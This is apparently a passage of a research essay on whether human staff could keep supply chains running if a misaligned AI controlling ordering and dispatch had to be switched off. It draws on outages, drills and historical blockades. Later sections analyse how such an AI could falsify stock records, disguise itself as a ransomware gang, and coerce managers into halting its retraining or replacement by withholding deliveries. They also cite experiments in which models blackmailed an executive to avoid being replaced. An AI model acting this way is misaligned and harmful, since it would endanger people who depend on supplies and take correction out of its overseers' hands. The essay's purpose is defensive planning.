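American pharmacies, meat plants and supermarkets got through the worst of their shortages within a few months, but health workers in poorer countries were still short of protective equipment after more than a year. *Availability and use of personal protective equipment in low- and middle-income countries* (Drouard, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) reports a phone survey of 1,554 health facilities in seven countries. More than a year into the pandemic, only 43% of them had a full set of the equipment the World Health Organization recommended. The share was 72% in Liberia and 8% in Guinea. In Bangladesh, 67% of hospitals had a full set, but only 3% of the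 smallest clinics did. Poorer countries had been short of masks before 2020, so the pandemic didn't cause the whole gap, but supplies hardly improved between February and August 2021, long after mask production had soared.

Zimbabwe lost some of its supply of medicines when India and South Africa restricted exports, and it ran short of malaria and HIV tests because manufacturers had switched to making COVID-19 tests. *Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Medical Product Procurement* cites a health ministry official who said that one maker of test cartridges had begun deciding how many each country would get. An AI that made such allocations for a manufacturer would have power over health ministries without having to cause the shortage.

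The lack of equipment made people ill. *Risk of COVID-19 among frontline healthcare workers and the general community* followed nearly 100,000 health workers in Britain and the United States through a phone app in the spring of 2020. Those who reused protective equipment tested positive at 1.46 times the rate of those with enough of it, and those with inadequate equipment at 1.31 times. Hospitals with the most infected patients may also have run out soonest, so the shortages may not explain all of the difference. In *healthcareCOVID*, a survey of 6,152 British health workers, the odds of illness or self-isolation were 1.7 times as high for those who sometimes treated COVID-19 patients without proper equipment as for those who never did, and 2.9 times as high for those who always did. Most of those counted were isolating with a suspected infection, and far fewer had tested positive.

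*Deciphering Multifactorial Correlations of COVID-19 Incidence and Mortality* reports that at least 40 patients died in Manaus, in the Brazilian Amazon, for lack of oxygen and other supplies. Vaccine shortages probably led to the most deaths. COVAX, the international vaccine-sharing programme, relied heavily on India, which halted most vaccine exports in March 2021 during its own second wave and did not resume deliveries to COVAX until November. Researchers at Imperial College London later estimated that vaccines would have prevented about 45% more deaths in low-income countries in their first year of use if each country had met COVAX's target of vaccinating 20% of its people.

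The pandemic hit demand, labour and transport together, yet people in rich countries still ate, which supports the view that supply chains are resilient. The clinics in Guinea support the fear of slow but broad harm. The outcomes differed largely because of money and the kind of good. Food has many producers, and most people can swap rice for pasta. A ventilated patient's muscle relaxant is harder to replace, and a clinic with little money can't outbid a hospital in Paris.

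The recovery from pandemic shortages is limited evidence of how well supply chains would withstand misaligned AI, because the software supermarkets used to restock kept working. Their warehouse and routing systems ran throughout the pandemic, even where the forecasts were poor. If AI systems at many firms misbehaved at the same time, those firms might lose the tools they used to recover in 2020. The pandemic does not show how much slower restocking would have been without them.

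### Stocks after the pandemic

During the shortages, many executives promised to hold more stock "just in case". Toyota had started doing this after the 2011 earthquake in Japan, when it had its suppliers keep two to six months' worth of chips. In early 2021 it kept building cars while rivals stopped their assembly lines. But the shortage outlasted the reserve, and Toyota cut its planned production for September 2021 by 40%.

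Other firms built up stock just as demand shifted. In the spring of 2022, the American retailer Target held 43% more inventory by value than a year earlier, much of which customers no longer wanted. It cancelled orders and cut prices to clear space. Managers learn from losses like these to keep less stock.

American businesses as a whole did not keep larger stocks. According to the Census Bureau, their inventories equaled about 1.4 months of sales before the pandemic, less than 1.3 in late 2021, and about 1.4 again in 2025. This average could hide larger reserves of a few critical parts, but it gives no sign that firms in general had stopped keeping inventories low.

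The war with Iran has set off another round of buying. In October 2026, manufacturers in North America and Europe were stockpiling as a precaution, and a gauge of North American stockpiling had more than doubled since September, according to EconoTimes' *Manufacturers Build October Buffers as Supply Shortages Stay Elevated* (2026). Reports of shortages had been above their long-run average for eight straight months, so these firms were competing for goods that were already scarce. GEP, the consultancy that runs the survey with S&P Global, thinks the extra stock could reduce orders later.

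## Whether human dispatchers could take over

Some companies have lost their ordering and warehouse software for hours or weeks, mostly because of cyber-attacks, and their staff had to keep goods moving with phones, paper and spreadsheets. Those outages are the best available evidence of what people could do if a firm had to switch off a misaligned AI. The experience of supermarkets in 2020 is weaker evidence because their software kept running.

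People who take over need:

- records they can trust of what is in stock, what is on its way and who ordered what
- colleagues who know the work, in large enough numbers and on shift
- a way to reach drivers, suppliers and customers that doesn't depend on the lost software
- authority to release goods
- buildings and machines that people can operate themselves

The lack of any one of these can stop deliveries. A wholesaler with skilled dispatchers and full shelves still can't ship a batch of insulin marked "on hold" if staff can only lift the hold in a system that managers have just switched off.

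### Backlogs and priorities

Suppose *d* orders arrive each day and people can handle *m* of them by hand. If *m* is less than *d*, then

backlog after t days = (d − m) × t

If 1,000 orders arrive each day during a software outage and staff can handle 400 by hand, the backlog grows by 600 a day and reaches 3,000 after five days. If the firm can handle 1,200 a day once the software is back, it clears 200 old orders a day and needs another 15 days to catch up, so a five-day outage disrupts deliveries for 20 days. If staff had handled 800 a day by hand, the firm would have caught up five days after the software came back.

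In the model, every customer waits. In practice, some buy elsewhere, which shortens the queue, and others order again because they have heard nothing, which lengthens it.

Which orders staff handle first can matter more than how fast they work. If they handle 400 orders a day in the sequence they arrive, an order placed at the end of the fifth day waits seven and a half days, whether it is for insulin or garden chairs. But if only 300 of each day's 1,000 orders are essential, the same staff can send all of those on the day they arrive and still handle 100 others. The backlog grows just as fast, but it contains only non-essential orders.

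This works only if staff can tell which orders are essential. If they chose 400 orders at random, they would send about 120 of the 300 essential ones. If they recognised 270 of the essential orders and filled the remaining 130 places at random, about 25 essential orders a day would still go unsent. Products are easier to rank than customers. Anyone can put infant formula ahead of crisps, but to learn which of 200 pharmacies has one day's insulin left, a dispatcher needs current stock figures or has to phone all 200.

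### What companies managed by hand

| Case | Time without the usual software | Share of normal work kept going | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maersk, 2017 | 10 days | About 80% of volume | Full rebuild took five weeks |
| Southwest Airlines, December 2022 | Software ran, but with wrong crew records | Less than half the schedule for several days | Cancellations lasted 11 days |
| UK air traffic control, August 2023 | About 7 hours | About 7.5% of flight plans | Last limits lifted after 9.5 hours |
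| Marks & Spencer, 2025 | Weeks to months, depending on the system | Food shops traded throughout; online sales stopped for about six weeks | Nearly all systems back by the autumn |
| Co-op, 2025 | About two weeks | Under 20% for some deliveries | Restocking began in mid-May |
| United Natural Foods, June 2025 | About three weeks | Perhaps 80% of sales | Near normal by mid-July |
| Asahi, 2025 | Nine weeks | October sales: beer over 90%, food under 80%, soft drinks about 60% | Delivery times normal by February 2026 |

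Asahi, Japan's largest brewer, kept up most of its beer sales without its usual ordering systems by prioritising popular products. On 29 September 2025 it isolated its data centre to contain a cyber-attack, cutting off its order and shipment systems in Japan. Staff took orders in person, by phone and by fax, according to Insurance Journal (2025). A spokesperson said in November that shipments were at 10% of normal, yet October beer sales had been over 90% of the previous year's. The 10% probably refers to the number of different products, because Just Food (2025) reports that Asahi was shipping about a tenth of its beer lines and concentrating on big sellers such as Super Dry. Its food division prioritised infant formula and baby food, but its total sales fell by more than a fifth.

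October's sales made the manual work look more effective than it was. Just Food (2025) later reported that customers had placed a surge of orders when shipments resumed, and that beer sales fell further in November. Asahi Group Holdings' *Measures to Prevent Recurrence of System Disruption by a Cyberattack* (2026) reports that, over the last three months of the year, revenue was in the low 80s as a percentage of the previous year's for beer, around 70% for soft drinks and around 90% for food. Many customers switched to other brands, which they could do because the rival brewer Kirin's systems still worked. One Tokyo bar switched after running out of its main Asahi beer within a week, and Kirin sold 19% more beer that October than a year earlier.

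The NotPetya attack took down the computer systems of Maersk, the Danish shipping line, worldwide on 27 June 2017. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said staff went ten days without IT while a large ship reached a port every 15 minutes, and that volumes fell by only 20%, according to iTnews' *Maersk had to reinstall all IT systems after NotPetya infection*. He was praising his staff, so the figure may be generous. Many of the containers that arrived in those ten days had also left port before the attack, following plans the software had already made. The attack still cost Maersk $250 million to $300 million, SecurityWeek reports, and the full rebuild took five weeks, according to *Delivering sustainable transformation* by Deloitte, which helped with it.

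The British retailer Marks & Spencer (M&S) disconnected its warehouse systems in April 2025 to contain a cyberattack. Staff did the forecasting, ordering and replenishment by hand, the shops stayed open, and food sales for the half-year rose by 7.8%. But the profit margin on food fell from 5.1% to 2.0%, a difference of nearly £140 million on sales of about £4.5 billion. M&S's *Half Year Results For The 26 Weeks Ended 27 September 2025* (2025) attributes most of the fall to waste and markdowns caused by manual stock allocation. People can keep shelves full without good forecasts by sending too much, but only when supplies are plentiful. In a shortage, the same guesswork would leave some shops throwing food away while others had none.

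The Co-op, a British supermarket chain that disclosed a cyberattack on 30 April 2025, had more trouble. Some deliveries ran at under 20% of capacity, according to SC Magazine UK's *Co-op Stores Hit by Cyber-Attack Related Supply Delays*. Retail Gazette's *Co-op reroutes stock to rural stores amid cyber attack disruptions* reports that the company asked suppliers to cancel warehouse deliveries because its system for exchanging orders with them was not working properly.

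The Co-op gave priority to remote shops, including the one on Islay, a Scottish island where it runs the only large grocery store, The Record reported. Several island and Highland branches still ran out of fresh fruit, bread and milk, and small independent shops filled some of the gaps, according to The Press and Journal. Even priority may not be enough for fresh food, because a shop with two days' milk that receives a fifth of its usual deliveries runs out in two and a half days. The Co-op had fully restored its ordering system by 14 May, according to Co-op's *Cyber Incident* (2025), but stocks only began to recover from that weekend (Sillars, 2025, *Co-op updates on recovery after cyber attack forced empty shelves*).

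United Natural Foods, an American wholesaler that supplies Whole Foods and many smaller grocers, took systems offline after a cyberattack in early June 2025. Warehouse workers reportedly tracked orders with pen and paper, and the disruption reached pharmacies in the company's Cub chain, according to Star Tribune's *Cub pharmacies, Twin Cities grocers facing disruptions in cyberattack on major distributor*. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the pharmacies were filling prescriptions again by mid-June. Most distribution centres were shipping by 13 June and electronic ordering was back by 26 June, according to the company's updates (UNFI, 2025). Progressive Grocer's *UNFI Revises Fiscal 2025 Outlook Following Cyberattack* reports that deliveries were close to earlier levels by mid-July.

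Those updates don't give the share of orders that staff handled by hand, but lost sales allow a rough estimate. The company lost $350 million to $400 million in sales by its own estimate, according to Nosh's *UNFI Sustains Up To $75M Loss From Cybersecurity Incident*. It normally sells about $1.8 billion of goods in three weeks, based on annual sales of about $31 billion. If the whole loss fell within the three-week outage, the company kept about 80% of its usual sales, though some systems were already back for part of that time.

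Manual work achieved least in British air traffic control, which handles aircraft rather than goods but is documented in the most detail. On 28 August 2023, the system that processes flight plans shut down, and its backup did the same within about 20 seconds. The system had processed about 800 plans an hour in busy periods, while staff could enter about 60 by hand, according to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024). The main centre had seven terminals for manual entry, so that rate meant about one plan every seven minutes at each. A second centre also had terminals, but its staff had not been trained to enter full plans.

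The engineer on call needed 90 minutes to reach the site. Nobody was in overall charge of the incident, and more than four hours passed before engineers asked the manufacturer for help. The manufacturer then found the solution in about half an hour. Airlines cancelled about 1,600 flights, according to The Independent.

NATS, the air traffic service, estimated that raising manual capacity to 80% would take about 200 extra staff and cost £10.75 million a year. The review put the total cost of the failure at £75 million to £100 million. Even if the extra staff could prevented all of that loss, such failures would have to happen at least once every seven to nine years to justify the expense. NATS also feared that typing in so many flight plans would cause dangerous errors, and the review panel accepted both arguments. A haulier could make the same calculation about dispatchers and be right about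 ordinary faults, but it would leave out the leverage a misaligned AI would have over a firm that can't manage without it.

The gap between Maersk's 80% and the 7.5% in air traffic control comes partly from how many decisions the work requires. One decision about a berth can bring in 10,000 containers, whereas each flight needs its own plan. Supplying groceries is closer to air traffic control, because a single shop's order can cover thousands of products. Managers can reduce the number of decisions by offering fewer products, as Asahi did, or by sending every shop a standard load.

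### When the records are wrong

In most of these outages, the software was unavailable and everybody knew it. A misaligned AI could instead leave a firm with software that still runs but can't be trusted. The nearest parallel is Southwest Airlines in December 2022, although that case involved no deliberate deception.

A winter storm forced Southwest Airlines to cancel many flights at short notice. A Southwest executive explained in Travel Weekly's *Did an unrealistic schedule precede Southwest's meltdown?* that the airline's crew-assignment program then couldn't place people on new flights because it hadn't recorded earlier changes to their schedules. Schedulers began matching crews to aircraft with pencil and paper. Many pilots spent hours on hold trying to report where they were, according to the pilots' union president's testimony to the US Senate (Murray 2023, *Written Testimony of Captain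 Casey Murray*).

Between 1,000 and 2,500 pilots a day travelled as passengers, and the airline flew 517 empty aircraft to where it needed them. Murray says that very few of the flights lacked a captain and first officer when Southwest cancelled them. His union blamed years of neglect by management and the chief executive blamed the weather first, but both accepted that the software could not keep up.

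Southwest recovered by cutting its schedule by more than half for several days to get crews and aircraft back into known positions. It cancelled 16,900 flights in all and stranded over two million passengers, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023). ch-aviation reports that the cancellations lasted 11 days.

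A warehouse could recover in a similar way by stopping to count its stock. If 20 people each check 50 shelf locations an hour, they can check 10,000 in ten hours. A random sample can show sooner whether the records are false. If 5% of entries are wrong, checking 60 gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If only 1% are wrong, it takes about 300 checks to reach the same chance. A random check would probably miss the falsified entries if an AI had changed only those for insulin, so staff should count essential goods in full.

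Records held by other firms can also help. Suppliers have invoices, drivers have signed delivery notes and pharmacies have receipts, and a wholesaler's AI can't change paper copies that other people hold. The firm's own backups are less reliable. Asahi restored its systems from backups it had confirmed were safe, but if an AI had been changing stock records for six months, every backup from those months would contain false entries.

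Staff would also have to stop the AI from sending instructions. Drivers may get a phone call from a dispatcher and a conflicting message in the usual app, so they need to know beforehand which one to obey. The firm could give drivers a printed number to call back, but it would need to do this before the emergency, because the drivers' phone numbers may be stored in the system that staff no longer trust.

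### Skills people no longer use

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why people find it difficult to take over from automated systems, drawing mainly on industrial plants. Designers automate what they can, and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People lose skills they don't use, yet taking over demands more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong. They also need to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators in manually controlled plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone called to an emergency doesn't have time to do this.

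Bainbridge also warned that the first supervisors of automated plants relied on skills they had learned by running plants manually, and that later generations would not have those skills. If 12% of a firm's dispatchers leave each year, about the rate at C.H. Robinson, and their replacements never dispatch by hand, after ten years only 28% of the staff will ever have dispatched by hand. She added that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely get to practise manual control.

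M&S could still draw on older experience. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2025) that shop staff had to work in ways they had not used for 30 years and that he was old enough to remember clipboards. A firm that has always used AI for dispatch would have no such experience to draw on.

Experiments with pilots suggest that some skills last longer than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' hand-flying held up fairly well even when they had practised little. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Dispatch is mostly mental work like this, so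 a dispatcher might still remember how to fill in a delivery sheet but struggle to keep track of 80 lorries.

Doctors may lose skill within months of starting to use AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In examinations done without AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so other changes could explain part of the drop.

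Mohammed Alzuhair, a doctoral candidate at Durham University Business School, applied the argument to food in a February 2026 article. He writes that firms treat manual procedures as a cost and gradually drop them, so staff are not trained for overrides they never expect to perform. In his scenario, loaded lorries wait because their release codes fail, and within days the records no longer match the stock on the shelves. People have to intervene "after about 72 hours", but firms have often removed the paper procedures those people would need.

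There is little evidence for the 72-hour figure. Alzuhair refers to "previous incidents" but does not connect the number to any of them, and he calls the scenario a stress test, not a prediction. He discusses the 2021 ransomware attack on the meat company JBS, but that does not support a three-day threshold, since JBS had its plants running again within about four days and said it had lost less than a day's production. The other outages don't support one either, since air traffic staff had to limit flights after two and a half hours, while M&S kept its food shops open for months. In these cases people had to step in almost at once, and how soon customers noticed depended on how much stock, or how many ready-made plans, the company had.

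His warning about lost procedures and training has better support. Britain's second air traffic centre had terminals but no staff trained to enter full plans, and M&S's general counsel, Nick Folland, advised other firms to make sure they could run their business "on pen and paper". Still, Maersk and Asahi kept much of their trade going by improvising, and a lack of written procedures does less harm while a firm still employs people who could write them.

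### Warehouses without aisles

Skilled staff can do little if they can't reach the goods. M&S's automated warehouse for online orders, at Castle Donington, was still out of action on 8 July 2025, more than 11 weeks after the company discovered the cyberattack and about a month after online sales resumed. Security work may explain part of that delay, but buildings designed for machines are also hard for people to run.

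In a warehouse with ordinary shelves and aisles, a worker with a printed list can do the same job as one with a scanner, only more slowly. Where robots carry shelves to the pickers, people can walk in once the robots have stopped, but the shelves stand close together and the software may have spread each product over dozens of them. Other warehouses use cranes to serve racks 30 metres high. Technicians can usually move these cranes with manual controls meant for maintenance, which may be enough to fetch a few pallets of medicine but not to supply a city.

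The densest designs have no aisles. They stack bins directly on top of one another in a large grid, and robots on the roof dig out the ones they need. In a stack 20 bins high, the average bin has between nine and ten others above it, and a full one can weigh 30 kilograms. If staff had also lost the record of what each bin held, they would have to open about 5,000 of 10,000 bins on average to find a particular bin.

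People therefore can't pick from such a grid by hand at any useful speed. They could keep the robots running under a simple control program if it works separately from the AI that decides what to order and who receives it. Staff would then type in the orders they had chosen, and the robots would fetch the bins. A firm can arrange this when it buys the equipment, but would struggle to arrange it during an emergency. It could also keep insulin and infant formula in an ordinary storeroom next to the grid.

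### Replacing one AI with another

Firms that can't do the work by hand may want to switch to another vendor's AI, which could work as fast as the old system. But there is much less evidence about emergency replacements than about outages, and changing logistics systems can go badly even when a firm plans it months ahead. In February 2018, the restaurant chain KFC moved its British deliveries to DHL, with a new partner for the stock software. Within days, more than half of its roughly 900 restaurants there had closed because they had no chicken.

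A new AI has to connect to the firm's suppliers, vehicles and warehouses, and it starts with the old system's records. If those records list 500 cartons of insulin that don't exist, even an honest replacement will promise them to pharmacies. The new AI may also copy the old system's decisions. A vendor would want to tune its model on the firm's past orders, but if the old AI had quietly undersupplied some clinics for a year, those clinics would look like small customers in the order history.

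Models can also pass on less visible traits. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave one model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it produce lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists picked up the trait, though the lists never mentioned owls. The effect generally disappeared when the two models were built on different base models. This is a reason to choose a replacement from a different model family and to check whether two vendors use the same underlying model.

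British air traffic control's backup system had its own power supply and room but ran the same software as the main system, so the flight plan that shut down the main system shut down the backup too. Two AI systems from different developers would differ more, though perhaps not enough. If they repeated each other's mistakes as often as the models that Kim and colleagues tested, comparing the two systems' orders would reveal only about 40 of every 100 cases in which both were wrong.

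Firms can prepare by running a second system that receives the same information as the first and proposes orders without sending them. Planners can investigate large differences between the two systems' orders, and if they have to switch, they already know that the connections work. The second system does not have to use AI. A spreadsheet that reorders insulin whenever a pharmacy falls below ten days' stock will waste some money, but any planner can read its rule and check the result.

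### Fallback duties and drills

Few laws require companies to keep goods moving without their software. The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive requires medium-sized and large food wholesalers and producers to plan for backups, recovery and crisis management. A firm can comply by restoring its computers quickly, without showing that its staff can work while they are down. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 requires councils and health bodies, but not supermarkets, to plan for emergencies.

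EU guidelines on distributing medicines go a little further, requiring wholesalers to define what staff should do if a computer system breaks down. Wholesalers must also test at least once a year whether they can recall a product, but the guidelines don't require a similar test of delivering one without software. Banks face stricter rules under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which requires them to test their continuity plans every year. Norman told MPs that banks keep several layers of backup and that no retailer could afford to do the same.

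The EU's AI Act will require that people be able to override or stop high-risk AI systems, but its list of high-risk uses leaves out most ordering and dispatch. Being able to stop the AI would also do little to help a wholesaler that can't deliver medicine without it.

Companies that plan for failures often rehearse only part of the response. The interim review of the air traffic failure found no sign that the organisations involved had ever practised together for such an event, according to The Independent's *Air traffic control meltdown inquiry highlights ‘lack of pre-planning’* (2024). Asahi has promised regular drills in restoring its systems, which shorten an outage but don't test whether dispatchers can keep working during one. Murray asked Congress to press Southwest for full-scale exercises that included front-line staff, who would have to do the work by hand if the systems failed.

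A decisive drill would switch off a real depot's planning and dispatch software without warning and leave it off for at least three days. One day is too short, because staff can get through it by using plans the software made the day before and working at a pace they can't sustain. The drill should begin on an ordinary weekend with only the usual people on shift. A neighbouring depot could stand ready to take over the essential orders if the drill went badly.

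The firm would need to measure:

- how many orders staff dispatched correctly on the first day and on the third
- what share of essential orders left on time
- how long staff took to reach every driver and major supplier
- which goods nobody had the authority or the means to release
- how many orders a day the depot could handle once the software was back

These figures supply *m* in the backlog model and the capacity for clearing the queue afterwards. A second drill should give the staff a stock list with deliberate errors, since in most real outages staff could trust their records. If they dispatch 700 orders a day with an accurate list and 300 with a doubtful one, 300 is the number to plan for.

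Whether 700 out of 1,000 is enough depends on how much stock is held further down the chain. It would be just enough if pharmacies held ten days of stock and recovery took 30 days. If the same depot managed only 500 two years later because its experienced dispatchers had left, the pharmacies would need 15 days of stock.

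## Whether control over deliveries gives control over people

If staff can't send out enough supplies by hand, stocks run down and people go short. The shortage gives an AI power only if people do what it wants in order to get their supplies back.

The economist Thomas Schelling drew this distinction in *Arms and Influence* (1966), a book about threats in war and diplomacy. An army can capture a harbour without the cooperation of the people who live there, but a government that threatens to shell the harbour until the enemy withdraws is using coercion, which works only if the enemy decides to withdraw. Schelling thought it was usually harder to make people do something than to deter them from doing it, partly because everyone can see them give in.

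### What a coercer needs

Schelling's account implies that a coercer needs:

- a demand that the target understands, with a deadline
- a threat that the target believes
- an equally believable promise to stop if the target obeys
- a target that is able to comply

An AI can easily write a demand, but timing it is harder. Schelling pointed out that a target can't comply if it has too little time and doesn't need to if it has too much. A pharmacy with 30 days' supply of insulin, for example, can use that time to find another wholesaler.

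An AI could make a threat to stop deliveries believable by holding back one depot's deliveries for a day. Managers would then know which systems it controlled. They might also doubt that it would go further, since they would have little reason to keep running an AI that had stopped delivering.

Making a believable promise is probably the hardest part of turning control over deliveries into control over people. No court would enforce an AI's promise, its developer might retrain it next month, and other copies might not keep it. People would have trouble making believable promises too. Managers who agreed not to replace an AI would have a strong reason to prepare a replacement in secret, and the AI would know this.

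Different targets can meet different demands. A warehouse manager can cancel an audit or widen an AI's access in an afternoon, but can't change a law or supply a thousand chips. It is therefore more practical to make a small demand of someone who can meet it than to make a large demand of a whole country.

A simple formula shows why the promise matters as much as the threat. Suppose that refusing leads to harm *H* with probability *p*. Complying costs *C*, and the coercer keeps its promise with probability *r*, so the harm still follows with probability 1 − *r*. Complying is the cheaper choice when

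C < (p + r − 1) × H

If a 20-day fuel shortage would cost a region £5 million a day, *H* is £100 million. Officials who are 90% sure of both the threat and the promise should accept a demand that costs less than £80 million. If they think the AI has only a 50% chance of keeping its promise, the limit falls to £40 million, and at 10% they have no reason to concede anything. Shortening the expected shortage from 20 days to five would cut each limit to a quarter. Officials should also include in *C* the cost of any further demands that giving in would invite.

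An AI that made a demand would reveal that it had aims of its own, which a late lorry doesn't prove. It would also reveal something about what it lacked or feared. For example, an AI that asked its owner to cancel a retraining session would show that it expected retraining to change it. Other firms that used the same model would then have a reason to check their own systems.

AI models have made threats in experiments. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, and several rival models did so in about 80%. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, and developers have since released newer models. But the threat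 came with a clear demand, a deadline and a target who could comply at once, and the AI didn't need to control any deliveries to make it.

An AI could hide by posing as a human ransomware gang. It could then plausibly demand money, but not that it be kept running. It might also lose control of deliveries, because firms such as Marks & Spencer and Asahi have responded to cyberattacks by disconnecting the affected systems.

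### Lorry drivers who held up supplies

Strikes and blockades by lorry drivers show what people have won by withholding deliveries.

| | United Kingdom, September 2000 | Brazil, May 2018 | Chile, October 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 week | About 10 days | About 4 weeks |
| Days to shortage | About 3 | 2 to 3 | A few, on top of earlier shortages |
| Days to concession | 62 | 3 for a first offer, 6 for the main one | 24 |
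| What the state conceded | A freeze on fuel duty and changes to lorry taxes | Cheaper diesel for 60 days, minimum freight rates and some toll relief | Military officers in the cabinet and a promise not to nationalise road haulage |
| How the state responded | Emergency powers over fuel and priority for essential users | Soldiers cleared roads and escorted trucks | A state of emergency, arrests and requisitioned trucks |

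In Britain, farmers and self-employed lorry drivers gathered outside the Stanlow refinery on the night of 7 September 2000 to demand lower fuel duty. The protest spread to other refineries and depots. Only a few thousand people took part, but many tanker drivers would not drive past them, and by 12 September about 3,000 filling stations had run out of fuel. The protesters went home two days later without winning any concession, but warned the government that it had 60 days to act.

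By then the Conservatives had overtaken the governing Labour party in the polls for the first time in eight years. On 8 November the government froze fuel duty and promised changes to lorry taxes, though it refused the general cut that protesters had wanted. Filling stations had been open again for weeks, so ministers probably acted because they feared losing votes or facing another blockade. In those weeks they had also agreed an emergency plan with the oil companies and the police. A second protest in November drew much less support.

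In May 2018, Brazil's truckers went on strike over the price of diesel, organising largely through WhatsApp groups. On 24 May, leaders of several associations agreed to suspend the strike for 15 days, but many drivers continued it because those leaders didn't speak for them. Three days later, President Michel Temer offered more concessions. Like the association leaders, an AI might be unable to keep its side of a deal if it promised to restore deliveries that other firms' systems controlled.

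A Datafolha poll found that 87% of Brazilians supported the strike, even though it had emptied shops and filling stations. The same share opposed paying for the settlement through higher taxes or spending cuts.

Chile's truck owners stopped work on 9 October 1972, after Salvador Allende's socialist government planned a state trucking company in the far south. Shopkeepers and many professionals joined them. A US Senate committee found in 1975 that some of the private groups that backed the strikers had received money from the CIA. This money may have helped the strikers hold out.

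The British management theorist Stafford Beer was helping the government build Cybersyn, a system meant to send daily production figures from state-run factories to a computer in Santiago. Its control room was not ready, but its telex machines, which sent typed messages over a network, already linked factories across the country. To get round the strike, officials used the machines to ask which roads were open, where goods were running short and where the remaining trucks were. At the height of the strike, the network carried about 2,000 messages a day, according to the historian Eden Medina's *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011).

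A popular account claims that Cybersyn let about 200 trucks do the work of 40,000. Two hundred trucks could not have replaced the whole fleet, but if each carried ten tonnes twice a day, they would have moved 4,000 tonnes a day, or about 1.3 kilograms for each of Santiago's roughly three million people. That could have covered basic food if the trips were short. A small fallback fleet can therefore be very useful if officials have clear priorities, good information and a network the other side doesn't control.

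Cybersyn helped Allende's government survive the strike, but the government still had to make political concessions. The strike ended in early November, after Allende had brought military officers into his cabinet and made the army's commander, Carlos Prats, interior minister. Truck owners struck again in July 1973 and were still on strike when the army overthrew Allende in September.

Governments can learn from a first strike, as Portugal's did in 2019. When tanker drivers struck in April, the government declared an energy crisis within two days, and the drivers secured negotiations within four. When they struck again in August, the government had prepared fuel reserves, minimum service rules, and soldiers and police to drive tankers. The drivers gave up after a week. Irish protesters had more success when they blocked roads and fuel depots in April 2026. The government cleared most blockades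 within a week, but it announced €505 million in support for affected industries and cut fuel duty until July.

### Slow pressure between states

Countries can hold out against shortages much longer than ministers facing empty petrol stations can. Britain began its naval blockade of Germany in August 1914. Germany started rationing bread early in 1915, and by the winter of 1916–17 many people in its cities were living largely on turnips. German officials later attributed 763,000 civilian deaths to the blockade, but another estimate is about 424,000. Historians disagree about how much hunger the blockade itself caused, because the German army also took men, horses and nitrogen from farms.

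Germany nevertheless fought for over four years. Its chemists made nitrates from air to replace imports from Chile, and in 1917 it resumed unrestricted submarine attacks on merchant ships, which helped bring the United States into the war. Germany asked for an armistice only when its armies were losing.

The clearest bargain came after the fighting stopped, when the Allies kept the blockade in place and Germany agreed in March 1919 to hand over merchant ships in return for food. The Allies had a specific demand that Germany could meet, and they had food to send. They lifted the rest of the blockade that July, after Germany ratified the Treaty of Versailles.

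Economic pressure between states has a mixed record. The economists Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott counted 40 successes among 115 uses of sanctions between 1914 and 1990. The political scientist Robert Pape, in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), accepted only five of the 40, mainly because he thought military force explained many of the others. Both counts leave out threats that worked before anyone imposed sanctions. A count of shortages caused by AIs would likewise miss cases where managers gave in before an AI stopped any deliveries.

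### Bargaining over the Strait of Hormuz

Iran's threat to close the strait did not prevent the war of 2026. America's military chiefs warned President Trump that Iran might close it, but he expected Iran to give in first and thought the US military could reopen the strait if necessary.

Once shipping had nearly stopped, Iran used rewards as well as threats. It let some ships from friendly countries through, and promised safer passage to countries that expelled the American and Israeli ambassadors. The United States responded by blockading Iran's ports from 13 April.

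Iran's largest gain came in June. Trump signed an interim agreement that waived sanctions and immediately let Iran sell its oil freely, while Iran agreed to dilute its highly enriched uranium (Associated Press, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war*, 2026). The US lifted its blockade on 18 June (Associated Press, *U.S. lifts blockade of Iran*, 2026).

The agreement set aside 60 days for further talks but lasted less than four weeks. The US reimposed the blockade after Iran attacked ships (Associated Press, *US Reimposes Blockade on Iran After Tehran's Attacks on Ships in Hormuz*, 2026). This removed the last remaining concession Iran had won in June, according to the headline of ABC News' *Trump's Strait of Hormuz blockade erases the last concession to Iran* (2026).

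Iran still had some bargaining power in August. It insisted that the Strait of Hormuz was the only issue under negotiation, according to *Why Iran is fighting to keep Hormuz at center of US negotiations* (Al-Monitor, 2026). The US seemed ready to let Iran and Oman manage the strait, hoping that Iran would later make concessions on its nuclear programme (*Iran-Oman deal over Hormuz takes shape as war-weary US looks on*, Al-Monitor, 2026). *Iran war diplomacy turns toward reopening Strait of Hormuz* (Elwelly and Alashray, 2026) reports that, after pressure from Qatar, Iran agreed to list its conditions for restoring normal traffic.

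By late September, negotiators were discussing a phased deal in which Iran would reopen the strait and the US would lift its blockade. The Straits Times' *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz* (2026) reports that neither side wanted to give up its leverage first, and that the collapse in July had made it harder to trust any new concession. Iran was willing to put its demand for transit fees in a side document because ending the blockade had become more urgent. The Gulf states rejected both the fees and Iranian control of the strait.

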